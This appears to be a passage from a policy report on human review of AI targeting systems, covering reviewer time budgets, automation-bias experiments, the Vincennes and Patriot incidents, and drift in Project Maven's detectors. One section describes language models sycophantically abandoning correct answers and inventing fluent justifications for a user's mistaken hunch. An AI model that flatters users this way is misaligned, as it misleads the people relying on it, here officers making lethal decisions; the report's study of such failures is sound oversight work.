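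To be competent, a reviewer needs to know what the target should look like and where the software tends to fail. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a reviewer who has spent six months learning one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next.

On paper, every officer in the chain may have the *authority to refuse* a target, but in practice it also depends on what happens after a refusal. If refusing delays the whole plan or counts against the officer, they have a reason to approve doubtful targets. Hegseth's memorandum makes funding for AI projects depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Managers who have to show heavy use could see a careful reviewer as an obstacle, though a good measure of mission impact would also count the mistakes the reviewer prevented.

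A reviewer's approval rate can't show whether these conditions hold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. One reviewer rejects 50 at random and catches two or three errors on average, while another rejects exactly the 50 wrong ones. Both approve 95 percent. An exercise with known errors on the list would show the difference between them.

### How long is there to check a target?

A hypothetical headquarters receives 1,000 targets in one day and has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours. Each target gets one check by one reviewer. Together, the reviewers have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or an average of 14.4 minutes per target.

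Realistic conditions reduce the 14.4 minutes available for each target. If meals, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of each shift, 10.8 minutes remain. If two people have to check each target separately, each check gets 7.2 minutes, even without breaks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose review at every stage, which would leave 4.8 minutes per check if there were only three stages. Keeping the full 14.4 minutes at all three stages would require 60 reviewers.

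Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on the target. A reviewer might confirm a launcher in an open field from a fresh image in two minutes, but confirming a house in a crowded town could take a day.

Reviewing some targets in advance leaves more time for the rest. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 are deliberate targets, and analysts have already spent two hours on each. That took 1,600 hours, or just under a week for the same 20 people. If each of these targets needs only a five-minute check on the day, the checks take 4,000 minutes. The remaining 10,400 minutes give the reviewers 52 minutes for each of the 200 dynamic targets. Dividing the day's working time by the number of strikes can therefore understate how carefully the staff reviewed the targets.

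The advance work helps only if the five-minute check can reveal what has changed since. Staff also have to reassess the likely harm to bystanders, because a building that is empty at night may be full at noon. Suppose 1 percent of the places on the list change their use each month and nobody updates the database. After a year, about 11 percent of the entries, or 91 of the 800, would be out of date. A reviewer who spent the five minutes comparing the strike order with the database would find that they matched in all 91 cases. Finding the errors would require a recent image or a report from someone who had seen the place.

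## Relying on the machine too much or too little

A reviewer with enough time and a recent image can still misjudge a target by trusting the software's output too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting output that one should follow. Calibrated reliance means following a system's advice only as much as its actual accuracy in the situation justifies.

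Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher, and an analyst accepts the label although a drone crew has just reported a truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. For example, the software draws no box around a launcher under a net, and the analyst misses it although its outline is visible in the image.

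*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates errors of omission with the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the car hit the trailer while the driver was watching a film. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

A wrong decision made with software isn't necessarily a case of automation bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and an officer has nothing else to go on, it is sensible to follow it, even though about 5 in 100 decisions will be wrong. To show bias, an investigator has to find something that should have made the officer doubt the output. The same standard applies to the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

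### Why better software can make errors harder to catch

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite in their West Point study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Arithmetic suggests one reason. A hypothetical reviewer catches 90 percent of wrong targets, mistakenly rejects 2 percent of correct ones, and checks 1,000 proposals from each of two systems.

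| | System that is right 80% of the time | System that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets on the list | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong targets the reviewer rejects | 180 | 9 |
| Correct targets the reviewer rejects | 16 | About 20 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 92% | 31% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but with the better system more than two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes. Colleagues will notice this, and the reviewer will learn to approve instead.

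Suppose the reviewer relaxes and catches only one wrong target in ten. With the better system, 9 wrong targets get through, still fewer than the 20 that got past the alert reviewer with the weaker system. But relaxing becomes dangerous when conditions change. If fog cuts the better system's accuracy to 80 percent and the reviewer stays relaxed, 180 wrong targets get through.

### From flight simulators to a nine-country survey

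Early research on automation bias came largely from aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared volunteers who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers who had it missed events it didn't report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Those without it did better at monitoring. In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea to military command. She argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse.

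*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

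Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

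The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to change them. Half of the advice was correct, so the fall to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Another result supports the first explanation. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

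The sample also included very few experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions completely right, and about three-quarters scored below 0.31 on a 0-to-1 background scale. The evidence that a little knowledge increases reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence about experts' reliance.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They offered 529 cadets in a compulsory course a tiny amount of course credit to take part, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

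Eight of the nine conditions varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the survey described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The main comparison covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

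| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice as high as the raw percentages because they leave out trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If the advice was wrong in half of the trials, civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of the 796 cases where they received it, or 18 percent, and cadets in 20 of 258, or 8 percent. The adjusted estimates differ slightly from these figures because they account for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge of and trust in AI, and probably also because they exclude people who skipped questions.

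### Did nearly half of them reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues count every unchanged answer after correct advice as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets and civilians both rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that cadets did no better than civilians. But the counts appear to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the figure for algorithm aversion could not have gone much above 50 percent even if nobody had changed an answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

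The practice scores allow a rough correction. Civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right and cadets 77 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were as accurate as in practice, civilians started with a wrong answer in about 382 of the 796 trials with correct advice. They corrected it in 78, or about 20 percent. By the same estimate, cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of 258 trials and corrected it in 29, or about half.

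On this estimate, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, a difference the published comparison does not show. The exact figures are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit. Civilians would have had to get about 80 percent of their first answers right to match the cadets' rate.

### What might explain the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but accept that their experiment cannot prove it. The practice scores point to a simpler explanation. With two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to resist advice. The adjusted estimates account for these scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, a person's background in AI made no detectable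 difference, which counts against AI education as the explanation for the gap.

Cadets were also about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst as for an AI. They may have trusted their own judgment more. That would have served them well here, since the advice was no better than chance, but the same reluctance would lead to avoidable errors with a system that was right 95 percent of the time.

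The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's attitudes to AI advice may well have changed between the surveys. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.

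The cadets had not yet served as officers, and no commander was waiting for their answers. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, such as failing to spot a launcher that the software had missed, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

### Can the person see the target?

A shooting experiment with Australian officer cadets found no sign that they relied on AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets watch short films and decide whether to fire a simulated remote weapon. In the films, a stranger carrying a weapon, or something harmless such as a camera or phone, approached friendly troops. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

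Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. An experiment with 81 people could miss a small effect, but the explanation is plausible, because the label "rifle" adds little when the rifle is in plain view. An analyst who receives a score based on thousands of phone records has nothing comparable to look at. Wood and colleagues warn against lumping different military systems together, and their warning applies to reassuring results like this one too.

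*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting work. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a targeting system in military use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no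 evidence of automation bias.

The participants' greater caution with the software than with human sources is a mistake only if the software is at least as accurate as those sources. Similarly, extra detail that leads people to approve more strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified.

Officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, so one reader of the blog wondered whether the soldiers in the experiment were more careful because they knew that researchers were studying them. The reports could be true even if the experiment reflects how soldiers normally think, since an officer who adopted Lavender's lists because the army allowed it may not have particularly trusted the software. Kahn and colleagues likewise distinguish an individual's automation bias from procedures that have staff trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

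Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about misplaced trust. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often limited their attacks partly because they could find only so many targets. If software finds fifty lawful targets a day, reviewers who trust it exactly as much as they should could still approve them all, and the destruction would increase.

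### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets will not command large headquarters for many years, so senior officers' views matter more for how forces use these systems now. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports Paul Lushenko's October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated a series of imaginary AI technologies that the Army might use in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technologies, including their purpose, their precision and the number of civilians killed, to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

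On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 where deaths were highest. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, though their trust was about as high under American regulation.

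These officers sound unlikely to defer blindly to software. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which, taken literally, expresses algorithm aversion. But what people say about trust may not predict how they act when 50 targets are waiting for approval.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe a "new AI-enabled military technology" on ground, air or space platforms. Many officers may have pictured a drone rather than planning software. They also knew how many civilians each technology had killed. An officer deciding whether to follow a system's advice does not know this, so the ratings partly measure approval of the outcome.

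### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The inquiry put much of the blame on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret the data as signs of one.

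Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because the crew rejected correct output. That stretches the term, since the inquiry describes people who misread and misreported data under pressure and who may not have believed the computer was wrong. More trust in Aegis would not have helped someone who misread its display. The inquiry recommended, among other things, showing altitude more clearly on the ship's large screens.

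The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a better example of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and then an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

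Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than identifying false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The crew therefore had few ways to discover the mistake. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

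Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army's way of operating Patriot as biased towards the machine and the Navy's way of operating Aegis as biased towards the person. Both approaches ended in disaster at least once. An order to trust the computer more might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado.

### Does training help?

CSET recommends thorough training for operators and formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. The West Point results are encouraging but come from comparing two existing groups. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to assign some people to take it and others to wait, then test both groups on the same targets.

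The nine-country survey gives a reason to run such a test before expanding short courses. People with a little background in AI changed their answers most often, so a brief introduction might make some operators more reliant on the machine. The Army's eight-hour Maven course could have this effect if it mainly teaches soldiers how to operate the software. The British findings on the Patriot crew suggest that this would be less likely if the course spent much of its time on the software's typical mistakes.

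People do not reliably learn to use a system well through experience alone. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite research on driver-assistance systems in which people began to misuse or misunderstand the technology after only a few encounters. In at least one study, drivers who first used a more capable system went on to place the same trust in others that might be less capable. Operators who move between military systems could easily do the same.

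### Showing how reliable the system is

People can match their reliance to a system's accuracy only if they know how accurate it is. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The description mattered less to people who distrusted AI in general. The West Point cadets responded more strongly, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was fully tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested.

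Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets reasonably responded to the description, but the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A reassuring label can therefore mislead careful people, as could the inflated confidence score on the Air Force's experimental targeting model. Operators need measured error rates for the conditions they work in, such as how often the software mistakes trucks for launchers in fog.

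Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli research, they removed the gap between human and machine sources and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs got people to question the output and verify it independently.

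### Answering first

An analyst who has to record an answer before seeing the software's answer can't copy it. Every participant in the two aircraft experiments recorded their own answer first, so the experiments don't show whether doing so helped. The best-known direct evidence comes from a civilian study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own decision first. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

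Answering first takes time, and people may defend their first answer against good advice. It is impossible where the software decides what the analyst sees, because nobody can assess 10,000 images in advance. A headquarters could instead give analysts a random sample of images without the software's boxes and compare their findings with the software's. The comparison would also reveal objects the software had missed, which none of the military experiments tested.

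### Independent checks and planted errors

A second reviewer who sees that a colleague and the software already agree may be tempted to approve the target without checking it carefully. Hiding the first reviewer's decision would remove that temptation, but the reviewers would still need independent sources.

Planting known errors among the targets addresses the problem of rare mistakes more directly. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. Suppose an exercise adds 50 false targets to a list of 1,000 that already contains 10 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the correct ones will be right in about 73 percent of rejections, instead of 31 percent, and rejecting a target will become a normal part of the job. In live operations, someone would have to ensure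 that no planted target could reach a firing unit.

### Language models that agree with the user

A further difficulty with conversational models is that their answers can depend on what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants, which sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. Those models are now old, but a newer one had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

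CSET warns that language models can also invent justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. An officer with a mistaken hunch could therefore receive a fluent argument for it and take that as confirmation. The officer would then be trusting both the machine and their own judgment too much. The aircraft experiments can't detect this effect because their advisers gave fixed answers.

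Agreement between an analyst and a model is valuable only when they reach their answers independently. Suppose an analyst is right 80 percent of the time about whether a building is in military use, and a model working separately is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 72 percent of cases and both wrong in 2 percent, so when they agree they are right about 97 percent of the time. If the model repeats the analyst's view, they always agree but are right only 80 percent of the time. An analyst who answers first should therefore not tell the model that answer, and should ask what the building is used for instead of asking the model to confirm that it is a headquarters.

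## Keeping data, models and software fit for use

Operators have to relearn how far to trust a system when its accuracy changes, which can happen even if nobody touches the software. Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions no longer match the data used to train a model, for example because the enemy has repainted its trucks or snow has covered the ground. Use itself doesn't cause drift, although the reporter Katrina Manson describes it as algorithms losing accuracy "with usage over time" in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview. A detector trained on desert data would do just as badly in its first snowfall if nobody had switched it on for a year.

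Upkeep involves more than correcting drift. The division of work below combines accounts of Maven with ordinary practice, and it varies between commands.

| Job | Who usually does it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh records | Analysts, and the units that own the records | Planners rely on a building's former use or last week's stock |
| Label new examples | Contract labellers, with analysts who know the equipment | The model never learns to recognise a new vehicle |
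| Retrain and retest models | Company engineers and government testers | Accuracy falls, or a new version cures one fault and adds another |
| Link databases | Military data teams and company engineers | Software counts one launcher twice |
| Keep networks and permissions working | Communications staff and security officials | A feed stops and the map shows yesterday's positions |
| Update software | Company engineers | Known faults and security holes stay open |
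| Withdraw a failing model | Commanders, advised by analysts and data teams | Some staff ignore the model while others still rely on it |

Neglecting routine maintenance can do as much damage as drift. Press reports attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab to outdated intelligence. Data feeds also fail. If each of Maven's 179 data sources worked on 99 days out of 100, and they failed independently, all of them would work on only about one day in six. Staff can cope with a missing feed if the screen shows the age of each report. Otherwise, they may mistake a launcher's last known position for its present one.

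### From desert to snow

The best-documented case of drift in Maven occurred when its detectors were used in new regions. Some engineers call this "domain shift" and keep "drift" for gradual change, but the repair is the same. Builders had trained the early detectors largely on drone video from the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the XVIII Airborne Corps, and the detectors failed again.

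The steps below combine Manson's two accounts of that winter with what a careful repair would require.

1. *First errors.* The detectors missed tanks in the snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so the staff couldn't use them to assess damage.
2. *Detection.* Someone has to compare the software's boxes with images that people have checked. In Ukraine, detection scores had dropped to between 10 and 30 percent.
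3. *Collection.* The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv.
4. *Relabelling.* People mark the tanks, the wrecks, and the barns and haystacks that resemble tanks from above. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that such negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven.
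5. *Retraining.* The staff rang Microsoft and Amazon Web Services and asked for better algorithms, sometimes overnight.
6. *Testing.* Testers need images that played no part in the training, preferably from other roads and other days. A model could score well on the same column of tanks just by recognising that road in that light. They should also rerun the old desert images, because training on snow can make a model worse at sand.
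7. *Release.* Officers set the threshold again, since a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean what it meant from the old one. Engineers keep the earlier version in case they have to go back to it.

Manson reports that scores recovered but doesn't give the figure they reached. She told The Wire China that the repair took time, so "overnight" probably describes single rounds of retraining. Both accounts come from the same reporter, so they don't corroborate each other.

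### The labels

Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The programme then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. Wrong labels distort test results as well as training. If 10 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector will score about 90 percent. The Maven team had no measure of how accurately people did the same task, so for a long time it couldn't say whether an algorithm was better or worse than an analyst.

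Labelling has since become a large business. Defense One (2024) reported that NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on it, probably over several years. Worldwide spending on labelling two years earlier was an estimated $800 million.

The spending will probably continue. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the agency would have to train new models for the equipment "or even behaviors that we want to prioritize", according to ExecutiveGov. Pierson adds that an analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Almost anyone can learn to label tanks, but distinguishing those two takes someone who knows Russian armour. Crews also keep changing their vehicles' appearance by adding screens and camouflage.

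More labeled data doesn't fix every failure. In 2023 the United States began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. The results were good enough to demonstrate to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the boats that carry these detectors need a second lens, because they have only one camera and a splash of seawater can interrupt the tracking.

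### Why a headquarters may not notice

The software's boxes can look as reliable as ever even after drift has made them less accurate. In a hypothetical example, 100 enemy vehicles stay in the same district from autumn into winter.

| | Autumn | First snow |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles the software finds | 80 | 24 |
| False boxes | 20 | 6 |
| Total boxes | 100 | 30 |
| Share of boxes that are correct | 80% | 80% |
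| Share of vehicles found | 80% | 24% |

Analysts who check every box will reject one in five in both seasons. The only change they will see is fewer boxes, and the obvious explanation is that the enemy has left.

To find out, analysts can check a random sample of unmarked images. Suppose staff cut the images into small tiles, one tile in 50 contains a vehicle, and an analyst needs ten seconds per tile. Searching 1,000 tiles would take less than three hours and turn up about 20 vehicles. A detector working normally would have found 16 of them and the one affected by snow about 5, a difference clear enough to show even in this small sample.

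Smaller declines take more work to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the analysts would need about 140 vehicles, which means 7,000 tiles and about 19 hours of work. A headquarters could do that every month but hardly every day.

The sample also has to come from the conditions that worry the staff. If 90 percent of the vehicles in the sample are in the desert, where the model finds 80 percent of them, and 10 percent are in snow, where it finds 24 percent, the overall detection rate is still about 74 percent. A supplier could truthfully quote that rate to a unit in snowy mountains, even though it would greatly overstate how well the model detects vehicles there.

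### How often to retrain

Neither the Pentagon nor Ukraine appears to publish a regular interval for retraining its models. The public record includes overnight rounds of emergency retraining in 2022 and the XVIII Airborne Corps's 90-day development cycles, which covered the entire software system. Wood and colleagues mention retraining in changing conditions as a potential advantage of systems that learn from data, but a unit benefits only if someone supplies the data and approves the result.

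Pierson describes approval as slow. Procurement rules treat AI as finished software, and approval processes freeze a model at the version that passed. Classification rules routinely keep developers from seeing the data they need for retraining. An analyst may have an image that shows why the model fails but be unable to send it to the engineer who could fix the model.

NGA has invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on intelligence’* (2026). That is quick for military procurement, but if every retrained version had to repeat the process, a detector corrected for snow in December would not be ready until March, when winter is nearly over.

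Skipping the tests would be worse in some cases, since one careless update can introduce the same mistake at every headquarters at once. As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including how they will test each one. Military authorities could similarly approve the retraining procedure and a minimum score on a fixed set of images, then let engineers release any version that passed.

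Pierson argues that computer vision is mature and that the main barriers to its use are institutional. Judging by Manson's figures for Ukraine, "mature" seems too strong. The two are easier to reconcile if "mature" means that a detector works after retraining on local images. In that case, slow approvals and closed networks are themselves a cause of poor accuracy.

### Records in spreadsheets and slides

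The main obstacle to the planning tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose is that units keep data about their own trucks, weapons and people in spreadsheets and slides. At almost every command the two researchers contacted, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system for targeting.

One example is a ship that reports half of its missile launch cells out of order. A planner needs to know which types of Tomahawk missile are in the cells that still work. That requires a maintenance report and a weapons inventory that identify the cells in the same way. If nobody has linked the two records, software will show the planner missiles that the ship cannot fire.

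Units that keep such records to themselves fear that outsiders will misread the data, overlook its limits, or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable but think the units should help connect the data properly instead of withholding it. They also say that top-level support for sharing has never been stronger, citing Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 order to enforce the department's data-sharing rules and keep catalogues of existing data.

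The Pentagon decided to strengthen its data strategy in a review twenty years ago and issued further guidance in 2021. Sharing of data on intelligence and unit locations has improved a great deal since then, but sharing of data on stocks, drivers and pilots' qualifications has improved little. Another order may not change that unless the units get something in return. A squadron keeps its spreadsheet accurate because it uses the spreadsheet every day. If the same figures become one more report to headquarters, the squadron may fill them in as carelessly as artillery units reportedly fill in their stock reports.

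The more practical proposal is for the Pentagon's AI office to pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, staffed with people who have done such work in industry, universities or the military. A team could work alongside the squadron and connect its spreadsheet so that nobody has to retype it. It could also run the checked samples, which neither a busy targeting cell nor the company that sold the model has much incentive to do.

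### Repairs by the people who use the software

Soldiers don't always wait for a team to maintain their software. Jon Lindsay, one of the two originators of the complement view, served as a US naval officer in Iraq. Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) studies how military personnel actually use their technology in operations, which he calls information practice. One of his cases is FalconView, a digital map for planning flights.

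During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircrews liked the maps in the official planning system, but there were too few machines and they often broke down. Moving one took four people and a cargo plane. F-16 pilots in the Air National Guard then worked with programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology on FalconView, a program for ordinary personal computers. Officials regarded it as a stopgap, and some loaded it with new requirements to slow it down. By 2009 it had 45,000 military users. Susan Landau, a computer scientist, retells the story in a book roundtable that opens with an essay by Grossman (*Book Review*).

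Copies first spread from user to user. According to *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView*, a government history, Special Operations Command adopted the planning package and added support for helicopters, and the Air Force, Navy and Army followed between 1997 and 2002.

*War Upon the Map* (Lindsay 2006), an earlier paper on the same case, explains why users can do this with software but not with tanks. They can write a program for a PC on a PC and copy it for almost nothing, and they know details of the job that are hard to put into a contract. They also change posts every few years, and their superiors judge them on flying or fighting, so the only person who understands a useful tool can easily leave.

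FalconView is weaker evidence that units can repair AI models in the field. The pilots had professional programmers, and mapping software is easier to alter than an object-detection model. A sergeant can write a spreadsheet macro or rearrange a Maven display in an afternoon, but retraining a model takes labelled images, computing power and a test set. Most field repair of AI will therefore change the tools and displays around the model rather than the model itself.

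Maven's trial in Somalia shows how much that can achieve. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), another interview with Manson, she describes the first algorithms used at the Baledogle base. They examined each still of a video separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered. A detector that finds an object in 80 percent of stills will drop its box about six times a second in ordinary video. The analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. Maven then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and tune the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Eventually the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

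### When local changes help and when they do harm

Lindsay's theory relates the value of local changes to the kind of problem a force faces. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military operations, explains the theory in a second roundtable (Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable XII-9*). The names in the table are Lindsay's.

| | Standard tools and procedures | Tools that users adapt |
|---|---|---|
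| **Stable, well-defined problem** | *Managed practice*: the best results | *Problematic practice*: changes do harm about as often as good |
| **Ambiguous or fast-changing problem** | *Insulated practice*: routines lose touch with events | *Adaptive practice*: users find better methods |

Forces tend to shift between the cases in the table because their enemies react. A standard system that works well gives the enemy a reason to behave unpredictably. The system then no longer matches events, and bad experiences eventually push its users to improvise. Once the enemy settles into new habits, the improvised tools become a burden and headquarters standardises again.

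A detector developed for desert and used in snow fits the description of insulated practice. Such insulation is hard for a commander to notice, as it was with the 30 boxes, so the theory is better at explaining why a force should change course than at identifying when. Biddle and another reviewer, Myriam Dunn Cavelty, also question how Lindsay chose his four cases and doubt that they do much more than illustrate the argument. Lindsay presents the book as conjecture.

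Local changes cause the most trouble when the results are shared outside the unit. For example, two brigades may face equal enemy forces, but one lowers its detection threshold to suit broken terrain and reports 60 possible launchers, while the other keeps the standard setting and reports 20. On the corps's map, the enemy would seem to be massing opposite the first brigade, and the commander may send drones and ammunition there unnecessarily. To avoid this mistake, the corps could let units adjust their displays and thresholds but require them to use common names for objects and attach the threshold to every report.

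Improvised software can also give an enemy a way into a military network, and Landau lists security among FalconView's weaknesses. In Somalia, the Maven team cut corners to get algorithms onto old systems with heavy cybersecurity requirements. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, told his people not to break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy. This got the software to analysts, but some policies exist because of earlier accidents, and a small team in a hurry is unlikely to know which ones.

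### Finding people to do the work

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce because it had not formally defined it. In December 2025 the US Army announced an officer specialty in AI and machine learning, known as 49B, whose members will learn to build, deploy and maintain such systems. The specialty should help with one problem that Lindsay described, since these officers can earn promotion for technical work, but they will still change posts.

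Derek Reveron, a reviewer in Grossman's roundtable, helped set up an earlier Navy Reserve programme that recruited people with technical skills to support special operations. The programme took many years and never fully met its goals, partly because the war changed so quickly that the team struggled to keep up with the skills it needed.

Analysts also help maintain these systems, but the work doesn't advance their careers. Pierson writes that agencies train and celebrate analysts for making their own judgments, not for supervising automated systems. An analyst who spends a day labelling haystacks produces no intelligence report, although the labels may improve thousands of later detections. Agencies that want good labels from their experts will have to count labelling as part of the job.

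### Waiting for the supplier

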